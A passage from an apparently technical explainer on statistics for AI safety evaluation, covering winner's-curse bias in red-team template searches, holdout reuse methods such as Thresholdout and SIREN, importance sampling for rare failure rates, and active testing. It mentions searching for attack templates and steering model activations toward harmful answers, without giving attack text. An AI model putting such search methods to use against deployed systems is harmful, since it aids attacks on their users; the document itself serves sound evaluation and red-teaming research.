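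An evaluator who looks for the worst performer, such as the harm category with the highest failure rate, makes the opposite error and overstates the danger. Fresh cases from the chosen category correct this too, but they give only a lower limit on the worst category's failure rate, because the search may have missed the worst one. If they show with 95% confidence that the chosen category fails at least 20% of the time, the same is true of the worst category. A frozen attack's success rate on fresh requests is likewise a lower limit on the best attack's success rate.

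### Consulting the held-out cases again

After a disappointing result on the held-out requests, the evaluator may find another template and test it on the same requests. If she does this 50 times and reports the best result, she has searched on the held-out set, and the reported result is again subject to the winner's curse.

If she fixes all her questions in advance, correcting for their number takes relatively few extra cases. She needs at most ln(40*m*)/(2*d*²) cases to estimate *m* success rates to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that close. For a margin of five points, that is 738 cases for one question, 1,520 for 50 and about 3,500 for a million. The number of questions she can answer with a set of cases therefore grows exponentially with the set's size.

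This correction does not work when each question depends on earlier answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, asked how many such questions can be answered accurately from one dataset. The safe textbook method uses a fresh batch of cases for each question, so 50 questions would take 50 batches of 1,520, or 76,000 cases. Reusing one set and reporting plain averages can fail after a single round of adaptation, because someone can use the answers to many harmless questions to construct one question for which that set's average is misleading.

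One remedy, borrowed from privacy research, is to add noise to the results the evaluator sees. The noise makes the algorithm that reports them differentially private, which means that changing any one record barely alters the probability of each possible output. The evaluator then learns about the population but very little about the particular cases in the set, so she cannot fit her next template to their quirks.

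| How the evaluator chooses questions | How she gets answers | Questions that *n* cases can answer |
|---|---|---|
| All in advance | Plain averages | Exponential in *n* |
| Each after seeing earlier answers | A fresh batch for each | Proportional to *n* |
| Each after seeing earlier answers | One set, with noise added to every answer | Nearly proportional to *n*² |
| In *r* rounds, each using answers from earlier rounds | One set, with a method that pays only for rounds that cause overfitting | Exponential in *n*/*r* |
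| Each after seeing earlier answers | One set, with an algorithm too slow for data with many attributes | Nearly exponential in *n* |

Later work that Dwork and colleagues cite showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm can answer many more fully adaptive questions than the *n*² in the third row.

### Thresholdout

In their paper on holdout reuse, Dwork and colleagues turned this idea into a practical algorithm called Thresholdout. The evaluator has full access to the search cases but can consult the held-out cases only through the algorithm:

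1. She sets a threshold, such as four percentage points, a noise level and a budget.
2. For each question, such as a template's success rate, the algorithm computes the average on the search cases and the average on the held-out cases.
3. If the two differ by less than the threshold, which itself includes some random noise, the algorithm returns the search average. She learns only that the held-out cases roughly agree.
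4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out average with noise added, and subtracts one from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

Agreement between results on the search cases and the held-out cases reveals so little about the held-out cases that it doesn't count toward the evaluator's limit on overfitting. She can ask exponentially many questions as long as she overfits only rarely. The number of times she can overfit grows more slowly than *n*².

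To show the danger of ordinary reuse, Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the records evenly into a training set and a held-out set. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation. The analyst then built a classifier in which the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations voted on the label. Over 100 runs, its average accuracy on the held-out records was above 63%. The analyst had used those records only to filter attributes and score the result, but every attribute that passed the filter matched the held-out labels slightly by chance, and combining 500 of them raised the measured accuracy by 13 points.

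When Thresholdout controlled access to the held-out records, the false accuracy disappeared, although the reported figures could still be off by as much as the four-point threshold. In a second version of the experiment, where 20 attributes carried a real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The experiment used less noise than the proof requires. By the theorem's formula, answering 50 questions to within five points with 95% confidence takes about 5 million held-out cases, even with a budget of one, while using a fresh batch for each question would take 76,000 in total. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that this problem is general. Even their improved bounds beat plain splitting only when the dataset and the number of rounds are both large, partly because such bounds must hold against an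 analyst who is trying to overfit.

Their alternative, Guess and Check, lets the evaluator use any method to guess an answer and a margin of error from one part of the data. The algorithm checks the guess on the other part. If the guess passes, she gets it back unchanged. If it fails, she gets a rounded answer from the held-out part, and later guesses face a stricter check. In their experiments, Guess and Check improved on the worst-case bounds by orders of magnitude and beat splitting even at modest sample sizes.

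With only a few hundred cases, an evaluator can use a simpler argument from Dwork and colleagues, which counts the possible sequences of answers. Suppose the held-out set returns only "pass" or "fail", and she consults it ten times before making a final measurement on the same cases. The ten answers can form 2^10 = 1,024 sequences, so a given search procedure can lead to at most 1,024 different final measurements. If she computes her final bound with an error rate of 5% divided by 1,024, the overall error rate stays below 5%. The upper bound after a final test with no failures then rises from about 3/*n* to about 9.9/*n*. If she agrees to stop consulting the set after the first "fail", only 11 sequences are possible and the bound is about 5.4/*n*.

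*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which studies AI agents that do machine-learning research, discusses a related proposal by Arora and Zhang. They estimate how far a model could have overfitted a test set from how much information it takes to describe the model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from that test set.

### SIREN

Splitting the fresh cases again can make better use of them. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method for systems tuned by searching over prompts or programs. SIREN starts after the search ends and uses a pool of test items that the search did not use.

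1. The evaluator freezes a shortlist of candidates from the search. The main experiments used six or ten.
2. She splits the pool at random into two halves and scores every candidate on the first half.
3. She turns the scores into weights with a softmax function, which gives a candidate with score *s* a weight proportional to exp(*s*/τ). A low "temperature" τ puts nearly all the weight on the top scorer, and a high one spreads it evenly.
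4. She measures every candidate on the second half and takes the weighted average. This is the expected score of someone who picks one candidate at random according to the weights.
5. She repeats this with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.
6. To get an interval, she estimates how much each item moved the final figure, both directly and through its effect on the weights. She multiplies these contributions by random numbers from a normal distribution, adds them up, and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the totals gives the width of the interval.

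The last step is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by randomly reweighting the data, without rerunning the search. Each item keeps the same random number for every model and search budget, so comparisons between them are also valid.

The simulations in which Zhang and colleagues knew the true scores support the method. In one, all candidates were equally good and each answered 500 items. With 50 candidates, the usual 95% interval around the best score contained the true score only 49.3% of the time, and the intervals that missed it were all too high. SIREN's interval contained it 94.4% of the time. In another simulation, they compared two equally good systems on the same items, one with 50 candidates and the other with three. Reporting each system's best score put the system with 50 candidates ahead in 94% of trials. SIREN's estimates for that system were off by at most 0.3 points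 on average.

The main experiments used the mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each of 11 open-weight models was tested on each subject with two search methods and four search budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. Compared with the expected score under SIREN's own weighting rule, which served as the reference, the best observed score was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN was within 0.2 points. SIREN's result on whether tuning had helped matched the reference in 167 combinations, compared with 109 for the best observed score.

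Much of this gap arises because the two methods estimate different quantities. The main experiments set the temperature to 1, and because scores lie between 0 and 1, the weights are almost equal. If two candidates score 40% and 30%, the better one gets a weight of only 52.5%. SIREN therefore estimated something close to the shortlist's average, which is lower than the score of its best member. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the best observed score and 0.24 for SIREN. That check treats the observed items as the whole population, so it cannot detect luck in which items the benchmark happened to include. The simulations are better evidence for the winner's curse than the benchmark results are.

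The temperature matters even more in a search for attacks. The same mathematics applies if a successful attack scores 1 and an unsuccessful one scores 0. Suppose a shortlist has one template that succeeds 30% of the time and nine that succeed 5% of the time. At a temperature of 1, SIREN's target is a success rate of about 8%. At 0.1, the value used in most of the simulations, it is about 19%. An attacker would use the best template and succeed 30% of the time.

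Lowering the temperature further brings the target closer to 30% but weakens the guarantee, which requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores. Under hard selection, where only the best candidate counts, the weights jump when the winner changes, so the theorem covers it only with smoothing or a clear enough gap between the candidates. In simulations with two candidates of slightly different quality, the winner often changed from split to split, and the bootstrap missed this variation. Coverage fell to 89.8% under hard selection but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% under softmax selection. The problem comes from averaging over different winners. If the evaluator picks one winner on one half of the cases and measures only that winner on the other half, the ordinary exact interval remains valid. This procedure is simpler, and the result for that one winner is usually more relevant to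 red-teaming than the average.

SIREN's guarantee also applies only to the shortlist from one finished search. Running the search again might produce better or worse candidates. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran the search ten times for one model on the law questions, using five development samples with two random seeds each. The weighted shortlist from one run scored 0.47 points below the average winner from all ten. The 95% interval ran from 2.98 points below to 1.89 above, too wide to show that the two were within a point of each other.

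### What splitting costs

The evaluator cannot use the cases saved for measurement in the search. Suppose one of 50 templates has a true success rate of 15% and the rest have a rate of 5%. With 100 requests per template, the search finds the 15% template about 88% of the time. With 20 requests per template, it finds it only about 32% of the time. The final interval is valid either way, but after the smaller search it will usually describe one of the 5% templates and make the system look safer than it is.

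Held-out sets become less reliable with repeated use, and information about them can leak. Teams consult them more often than planned, and competitions run by the company Kaggle have shown the effect when scores dropped on a final, unused test set. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) examines search loops in which a language model writes programs and keeps those that score well. In these loops, the program code itself overfits, and the task description can leak information about the test. The usual advice, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats, is to keep a test set private and add new examples regularly.

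Refreshing a test set is easy when a program generates the cases. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026), which studies how numbers leak across linked prompts, consulted its test set several times while developing some of its attacks. It then froze the attack and confirmed its main result on 60 simulated firms from a newly generated set of 300. Dangerous-capability tasks that human experts write by hand are harder to replace.

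Rare failures are the hardest problem for splitting. If a failure occurs on one input in a thousand, a fresh random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it, so a clean sample does not show that a failure found by the search was spurious. The evaluator would need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

She can do better if she can describe where the failure happens. For the chatbot described earlier, which fails on 30% of requests in a rare dialect, 100 fresh requests from ordinary traffic would probably contain no failure in that dialect, while 100 fresh requests in the dialect would produce about 30. If she knows the dialect's share of traffic, she can multiply it by the dialect's failure rate to find how much the dialect adds to the overall rate.

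## Correcting a biased search by importance sampling

Multiplying a group's failure rate by its share of traffic is a simple form of importance sampling, a standard simulation method. Importance sampling corrects each result for how much the search oversampled or undersampled that kind of case, so the evaluator can include the failures the search found in her estimate without measuring again on fresh cases. To make this correction, she has to know the probability with which the search drew each case.

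### The estimator and its conditions

Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of case *x* under the distribution of interest, such as ordinary traffic. Let *Q*(*x*) be its probability under the proposal distribution, which is the one the search actually samples from. The importance weight is *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). *F*(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. After *n* draws, the estimate of the failure rate *p* is the mean of weight times failure:

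estimate = (1/*n*) × the sum of *w*(*x*)*F*(*x*) over the *n* draws

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true rate. The average value of a single term is the sum, over all cases, of *Q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)] × *F*(*x*). The *Q*(*x*) cancels, leaving the sum of *P*(*x*)*F*(*x*), which is *p*.

The cancellation works only under the support condition, which requires *Q*(*x*) to be above zero for every case that users can send and on which the system can fail. If the search has no chance of sampling some of those cases, weighting cannot correct for their absence, and the estimate is too low on average by exactly their contribution to the failure rate.

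The variance of the estimate is (*p* × *W* − *p*²)/*n*, where *W* is the average weight of the failures that users would meet in ordinary use. Under random sampling every weight is 1, so *W* is 1 and the variance is the usual *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A search therefore gives a lower variance than random sampling only if *W* is below 1. A search that finds many failures can still have a *W* above 1 if it rarely draws some of the failures users would meet, because those failures get large weights.

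### An unbiased estimate that usually reads low

The chatbot from the earlier example fails on 30% of requests in group G (2% of traffic) and on 0.4% of all others, so its overall failure rate is 0.99%. Suppose the searcher, who took 80 of his 100 cases from G, chose each case by a known rule, drawing a random request from G with probability 0.8 and a random request from the rest with probability 0.2.

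Each case in G then has a weight of 0.02/0.80 = 0.025, and each case outside G has 0.98/0.20 = 4.9. The expected estimate is 0.8 × 0.30 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.004 × 4.9 = 0.00992, which is the true rate.

The estimates average to that correct figure over many runs, but a single run almost never comes close to it. The search draws only about 20 cases outside G, and they fail so rarely that in about 92% of runs none of them does. The estimate then comes only from the roughly 24 failures in G, which add 0.025 percentage points each, so it centres on 0.6%. In about 7% of runs, one case outside G fails and adds 4.9 percentage points, which raises the estimate to about 5.5%.

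The usual error bars are also misleading. In a typical run with 24 failures in G and none outside, the textbook 95% interval is 0.39% to 0.81%, which looks precise but excludes the true rate. Across all possible runs, the interval contains the true rate only about 14% of the time, because it is based on the spread of the observed results, and most runs don't include the results that cause nearly all the variance.

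An evaluator who gets 5.5% will be tempted to treat it as a fluke and rerun the search. But the method is unbiased only if such runs are included, so if she discards them, her published estimates will average about 0.6%.

### Choosing where to sample

In theory, the best proposal draws only failures, each in proportion to its probability in ordinary use. Every draw then has a weight of *p*, so one draw gives the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing where all the failures are, but evaluators can try to approximate it.

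Evaluators usually know, at best, the probability of failure for each kind of case. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that the variance is lowest in that case when the proposal is proportional to *P*(*x*) times the square root of that probability. For the chatbot, this proposal puts only 15% of the draws in G.

| Share of draws in G | Standard error with 100 draws, in percentage points | Runs with no failure outside G |
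|---|---|---|
| 2% (random sampling) | 0.99 | 67% |
| 15% (square-root rule) | 0.72 | 71% |
| 60% (in proportion to expected failures) | 0.99 | 85% |
| 80% (the original search) | 1.39 | 92% |

All four proposals give the same estimate on average. The original search found 24 times as many failures as random sampling would, but its estimate has about twice the variance. The searcher would have estimated the overall rate more precisely by ignoring his hunch and sampling at random. The square-root rule cuts the variance by almost half. This gain is useful but modest, because 40% of this chatbot's failures lie outside G and remain hard to find.

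Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, used the rule to test simulated agents that drove a car or kept a humanoid body standing. They trained a predictor of failure on records of earlier, weaker versions of each agent, which failed more often. The method assumes that the final agent fails in related situations. It estimates the failure rate in four steps:

1. Draw a starting situation from the natural distribution.
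2. Keep it with probability √*f*, where *f* is the predicted probability of failure. Otherwise discard it and draw again.
3. Run the agent from the situations kept and divide each failure by √*f*.
4. Average the results and multiply by the mean of √*f* over a large number of natural situations.

The evaluator must be able to sample from the natural distribution but doesn't need to know its probabilities. A poor predictor wastes runs but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as its predictions stay above zero. For the chatbot, she could get the 15% proposal by testing every dialect request in a random stream of traffic and one in nine of the others.

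The headline speedups reported by Uesato and colleagues come from a different procedure, which tries to find one failure as fast as possible by taking the worst-looking situation from each random batch. In the median comparison, this needed 198 times fewer runs than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Random testing needed about 110,000 runs to see the humanoid fall once. A search for one failure needs no weights, and its speedup is weak evidence of how quickly the same search could measure a failure rate.

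The cross-entropy method chooses a proposal from a family with adjustable settings. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used it to estimate how often a language model answers a given query harmfully. They made each proposal by altering the model's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers. They sampled answers under randomly chosen settings and had a judge model mark the harmful ones. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the mixture of proposals they sampled from. They then chose the settings that made these weighted answers most probable. This minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, from the ideal proposal to the chosen one.

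The proposal that minimises this divergence may not minimise the variance. If the evaluator of the chatbot can adjust only the share of draws from G, the cross-entropy method sets that share to 60%, because 60% of failures are in G. As the table shows, that is no better than random sampling. The method works best when the family includes a proposal close to the ideal one. It also needs some failures to learn from, and if the first round contains none, every setting looks equally good. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that importance sampling will probably not give a positive estimate where examples of the behaviour are hard to find.

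### Learning the proposal during the run

The proposal can change after every result, and *Stochastic adaptation of importance sampler* (2007) notes that it may depend almost arbitrarily on earlier samples. If the number of draws is fixed in advance, the estimate stays unbiased as long as each proposal uses only what the evaluator knew before that draw, and each weight uses the draw's probability under the proposal that produced it.

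Under these rules, each weighted result has an expected value of *p* whatever happened before it, even though earlier draws influence later ones. *Safe and adaptive importance sampling* (2019) shows that the running total of the errors is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next change is always zero.

Suppose the chatbot's searcher draws 50 cases from ordinary traffic, notices the dialect, and then draws 50 more, 80% of them from G. The first 50 cases should each have a weight of 1. The later ones should have a weight of 0.025 if they are in G and 4.9 if they are not. If he uses the later weights for all 100 cases, his estimate will average 1.46%. The software therefore has to record each case's probability when it is drawn, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

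Having to learn where to sample makes estimates less precise when the sample is small. According to *Asymptotic optimality of adaptive importance sampling* (2018), this loss of precision vanishes as the sample grows, under fairly mild conditions. But *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) warns that badly calibrated weights from early in a run can persist and greatly increase the variance. An adaptive search may also wrongly learn to avoid some cases. If 20 cases outside G pass, a program that looks for failures will sample there even less, which raises the weight of the next failure it finds there.

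This freedom covers the choice of the next draw, but not a choice among finished estimates. Suppose an evaluator runs the 80% search five times and reports the run with the smallest estimated standard error. At least one run will almost certainly have no failure outside G, and such runs look the most precise, so she will usually report about 0.5%. Each run's estimate is unbiased on its own, but selecting one this way introduces bias. She could instead average all the runs by a rule fixed beforehand, as Wu and Hilton do with the successive stages of one of their methods. Or she could use preliminary draws to choose a proposal and compute the estimate from new ones, which applies the held-out principle.

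### How many draws are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the method often needs about exp(*D*) draws, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the distribution of interest. For rare failures, the distribution of interest is the distribution of failures in ordinary use. This threshold for the number of draws is sharp on a logarithmic scale if the logarithms of the weights cluster around their mean. The estimate is probably far too low until the number of draws passes the threshold, after which it is probably close to the true value.

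The chatbot search shows why the clustering condition matters. Its *D* is about 3, so exp(*D*) is about 20, but 20 draws are plainly not enough. The theorem accounts for this with a term that measures how widely the logarithms spread. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replaced the threshold with an exact condition on the ratio of a failure's weight to *p*, where the failure is drawn at random from ordinary use. As failures get rarer or the problem gets larger, the estimate converges to the true rate if and only if this ratio becomes negligible compared with *n*.

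In the chatbot search, the ratio is 2.5 for the 60% of failures in G but 494 for the 40% outside it. The searcher therefore needs many times 494 draws. Under random sampling, the ratio is 1/*p*, or about 101, for every failure. *D* did not show the high ratio outside G because it averages over all failures.

These formulas require knowledge that an evaluator rarely has, so people rely on diagnostics computed from the run itself. The most obvious one, the estimated variance, is unreliable. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it within a certain number of draws, which is the same for every problem, however hard. In one of their simulations, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small over a million draws and falsely suggested convergence.

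The effective sample size is more useful. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and it equals *n* when all weights are equal. For 80 weights of 0.025 and 20 weights of 4.9, it is about 21, so the estimate effectively depends on the 20 cases outside G. Evaluators get this warning even when none of those cases fails.

But the effective sample size doesn't depend on which cases fail. Under the square-root rule, the variance is almost half as large as with 100 random cases, yet the effective sample size is about 88, which suggests a small loss. The effective sample size also doesn't account for cases the search has not drawn. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which many cases are equally likely under the proposal, but the distribution of interest puts just over half its probability on one of them. Until the search draws that case, all the observed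 weights are equal, so the effective sample size equals the number of cases drawn, its maximum.

They raised this example as an objection to their own diagnostic, which is the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated simulations. They suggest checking that this share is below a threshold such as 1%. In the chatbot search the share is 4.9/*n*, which drops below 1% after 490 draws, yet two-thirds of runs with 500 draws contain no failure outside G. Weights that pass this check can therefore be adequate for estimating a common property of traffic but not a rare one.

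### Keeping the weights bounded

A defensive mixture takes a fixed share *a* of the draws from the distribution of interest, *P*, and the rest from the search distribution, *Q*. Every draw, whichever distribution it came from, gets the weight *P*(*x*)/[*aP*(*x*) + (1 − *a*)*Q*(*x*)], which can't exceed 1/*a*. In the worst case, the estimate is about as accurate as one from the *a* × *n* draws from *P* alone.

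If the chatbot's searcher takes half his draws from ordinary traffic and half from his original search, 41% of his cases will come from G. The largest weight falls from 4.9 to 1.66, and the standard error falls from 1.39 percentage points to 0.82. The search is now better than random sampling instead of worse, and the searcher doesn't need to know any failure rates to make this change.

Evaluators who sample text from a language model have to mix more carefully. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. There are two ways to mix the original model with an unsafe one:

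- **Whole outputs.** A single random choice decides which model writes the entire answer. The original writes it with probability *a*, so the weight is at most 1/*a*.
- **Token by token.** Each token comes from a blend of the two models, with share *a* from the original. The weight contributed by each token is at most 1/*a*, but an answer of *T* tokens multiplies *T* such factors, so the bound is (1/*a*) to the power *T*.

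With *a* = 0.5 and 100 tokens, the first bound is 2 and the second is about 10³⁰. The second bound is too large to give a useful guarantee, even though actual weights will usually be far below it because the two models agree on most tokens.

Angell and colleagues blend the original and unsafe models token by token. Any answer the original can write remains possible, so the support condition holds. The unsafe model influences only the first part of the answer, and the original writes the rest. After the switch, each token has the same probability under the proposal and the original, so it contributes a factor of 1 to the weight. If the switch comes after ten tokens, the bound on the weight with *a* = 0.5 is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A whole-output mixture would give a much tighter bound for little extra work, since an evaluator who has both models can compute the probability of the finished answer under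 each.

### Intervals for heavy-tailed weights

Weights are heavy-tailed when a few rare, very large ones account for much of the variance. The textbook interval then fails as it did for the chatbot. The ordinary bootstrap also fails, because resampling the observed results can't produce a failure that the run didn't contain.

The evaluator can always set a lower limit on the true failure rate. Weighted failures are never negative, so the chance that their average exceeds 20 times its expected value is at most 5%. She can therefore state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at least one-twentieth of her estimate. This limit is crude, but it requires no assumption about the tail of the weights' distribution.

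An upper limit, which matters more for a safety claim, requires a known maximum weight. If the weights never exceed *M*, the failure rate in ordinary use is at most *M* times the rate under the proposal. If none of the *n* draws fails, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 3*M*/*n*. For 100 draws from the chatbot search with no failures, the bound is about 15%, compared with 3% for 100 random cases with no failures. With a defensive mixture, the bound is 3/(*an*), the same as the ordinary draws would give alone.

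Without an assumption about where failures lie, no proposal distribution can improve on the random sample's upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate when all *n* tests pass. A system that failed on every kind of input at a rate of 3/*n* would pass all *n* tests about 5% of the time, whichever inputs the evaluator chose. Importance sampling can make an estimate more precise when the search finds failures.

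When some draws do fail, the best interval depends on the weights. If they take only a few values, as in the chatbot search, the evaluator can compute an exact Clopper–Pearson bound for each group, split the 5% allowance for error between the groups, and add the bounds, weighting each by its group's share of traffic. With 24 failures in 80 cases from G and none in 20 from outside, the upper bound is about 17%, which is high mainly because only 20 cases came from the 98% of traffic outside G. If the weights vary continuously below a known maximum, she can use intervals for bounded quantities, and those based on betting also let her stop at any time. If the weights have no known maximum, she should report the estimate and the effective sample size without an upper bound.

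### Active testing

Importance sampling is easiest when the test inputs already exist and only the scoring is expensive. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that starts from a pool of unlabelled inputs. A surrogate model predicts which inputs the system probably gets wrong, the evaluator draws one at random with probabilities based on those predictions, and a person labels it. The evaluator may retrain the surrogate on each new label. The estimand is the average loss over the pool of *N* inputs, so each input has a known probability of 1/*N* under the distribution of interest.

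Ordinary weights don't quite work here because the evaluator never labels the same input twice. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived two corrections. The first, PURE, uses the fact that the losses of labelled inputs are known exactly. After each draw, it adds those known losses to a weighted estimate for everything still unlabelled, then averages these estimates over all the draws. This is unbiased but gives earlier draws too much influence. The second, LURE, evens this out. If the evaluator labels *M* inputs in total and drew the *m*th with probability *q*, LURE gives it the weight

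*v* = 1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1]

Suppose an evaluator labels 100 of 1,000 inputs. If the first input she draws was five times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling, its weight is 0.28. If it was a fifth as likely, its weight is 4.6. All the weights are 1 if she samples uniformly, or if she labels the whole pool, since nothing is then left to estimate.

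The choice of *q* may depend on any labels she has already seen but not on later ones, and every remaining input needs a probability above zero. Farquhar and colleagues show that if some inputs have no chance of being picked, both estimates are too low on average by those inputs' share of the total loss.

Kossen and colleagues make *q* proportional to the expected loss. When the loss is either 0 or 1, this is the 60% row in the chatbot table, which is no better than random sampling. The square-root rule is better whenever the surrogate's predictions of which inputs will fail are uncertain. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this rule that also works for other kinds of loss.

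They also use easily obtained predicted labels. From each true loss they subtract the loss implied by the predicted label, after centring the predicted losses to average zero over the pool. This doesn't change the expected estimate, and it reduces the variance if the predictions track the true labels. They mix in some uniform sampling (a defensive mixture) to keep every sampling probability above zero. They prove that their intervals reach the stated coverage as the sample grows. Such a large-sample guarantee is weakest when failures are rare, because a run of ordinary length may contain none of the failures with large weights.

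Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation needed by using a small, fixed surrogate. On text-classification tasks, this typically reduced the error by 25% to 50% compared with random testing. The method did badly in one case, where a strong surrogate guided the testing of a strong model on film reviews, and Berrada and colleagues traced the problem to wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the model's loss was highest, 75% were mislabelled. A good surrogate predicts that the model will be right on such a review and so gives it a low probability of being drawn. If the review is drawn anyway, it probably combines a large loss with a large weight. Scoring mistakes can therefore distort a weighted estimate more than a plain average.

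Berrada and colleagues also offer a bootstrap estimate of the error from a single run. They state that it has no theoretical guarantee of convergence. Its intervals are for the size of the error, not for the model's average loss.

### Testers whose choices have no known probability

Human red-teamers, who try to make a system misbehave, don't sample from a known distribution, so nobody knows how likely a particular tester was to think of a particular prompt. Often nobody knows how likely a user is to send that prompt either, in which case both the numerator and the denominator of the importance weight are unknown. Many automated searches have a similar problem, because a program that always tries the most promising case gives every other case a probability of zero.

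An evaluator could fit a model of the testers' choices afterwards. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on causal methods in AI evaluation, describes doubly robust estimation, which combines a model of how cases were selected with a model that predicts the results. The estimate converges to the true value if either model is correct. This helps when an algorithm selected the cases and recorded its selection probabilities. With human testers, both models are guesses, and neither has any data on the region that no tester thought of.

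Randomising part of the selection solves the problem for a fixed pool, such as a log of past requests. Farquhar and colleagues point out that any selection method becomes usable if the evaluator picks uniformly at random with some probability and otherwise follows the method. Suppose an evaluator runs 500 tests from a log of 10,000 requests, with a computer picking at random 20% of the time and a tester picking the rest. The estimate is unbiased, but it depends almost entirely on the 100 random picks, because a request that the tester was nearly certain to choose represents only itself.

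Testers contribute more if they rate or shortlist requests and leave the final draw to the computer. If a tester marks 500 suspicious requests in the log and the computer draws 50 at random, each of those 50 represents ten requests on the list. This is stratified sampling, in which the evaluator divides traffic into groups, samples at random within each group, and weights each group's result by its share of traffic when combining them. Berrada and colleagues note that earlier work on active testing also used stratified sampling, for example by grouping inputs by the model's confidence.

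Stratification requires knowing each group's share of traffic. If the dialect made up 1% of traffic instead of 2%, the chatbot's overall failure rate would be 0.7%, and at 4% it would be 1.6%. The evaluator can usually estimate the share with little effort by classifying a large random sample of requests, without testing the system on them.

When testers invent prompts from scratch, the safest course is to report the failures they find separately and base the failure rate on a random sample alone. If an evaluator has 400 tests by red-teamers and 100 on random requests, and none of the random tests fails, her upper bound on the failure rate is 3%, regardless of how many of the other 400 failed.

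## Tests of rare-failure estimators on language models

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average for any model, but an evaluator also needs to know how close a single run will come. Researchers test this on failures whose true rate they can measure by brute force, comparing that rate with the estimator's answer on a much smaller budget. Such tests can't cover the rarest failures, because brute force can't measure their rates. For harmful answers from open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, reweighted search has matched brute force down to rates of about one in 10,000. Tests at rates of one in a billion cover only artificial failures in smaller models.

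### Single-token failures in small transformers

Later tests followed the design that Wu and Hilton used in 2024. They tested three very small transformers (the kind of neural network behind language models), with one, two and four layers. They counted a failure whenever a model's next token was one particular token. The token itself was harmless, but this definition meant that no judge was needed to decide whether a failure had occurred. The inputs were random strings of 21 to 34 tokens from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The models always output the token with the highest probability, so the same input always gave the same output.

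To get ground-truth rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They picked up to 256 tokens per distribution with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. Random sampling is of little use at that budget. If a token's rate is one in ten million, there is a 99.3% chance that 65,536 random inputs will produce no example of it.

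Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target token and reweight those inputs. The first treats each position in the input separately and favours tokens that raise the model's score for the target token. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that produce the target only when they appear together.

The other two methods extrapolate, so they don't need to find a triggering input. They run the model on random inputs, record its internal activations just before the output, and estimate how often such activations would produce the target. The better one splits each activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent, so it can pair every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between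 the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true rate *p* as *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
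| Search, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

An estimate that is about four times too low, or 11 times too high, has a loss of 1.48. Both search methods beat both kinds of extrapolation, and the random walk did best on the largest model. But results varied a lot with the input distribution. On the four-layer model, the random walk's loss was 0.55 for one distribution and 2.30 for another.

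### When the search finds nothing

These losses make the search methods look better than they are. A reweighted estimate is a sum over the failures found, so if the search finds none, the estimate is exactly zero whatever the true rate. This happened often for the rarest tokens. The random walk moves towards inputs that give the target token a high score, but that score can rise a lot and still be lower than another token's.

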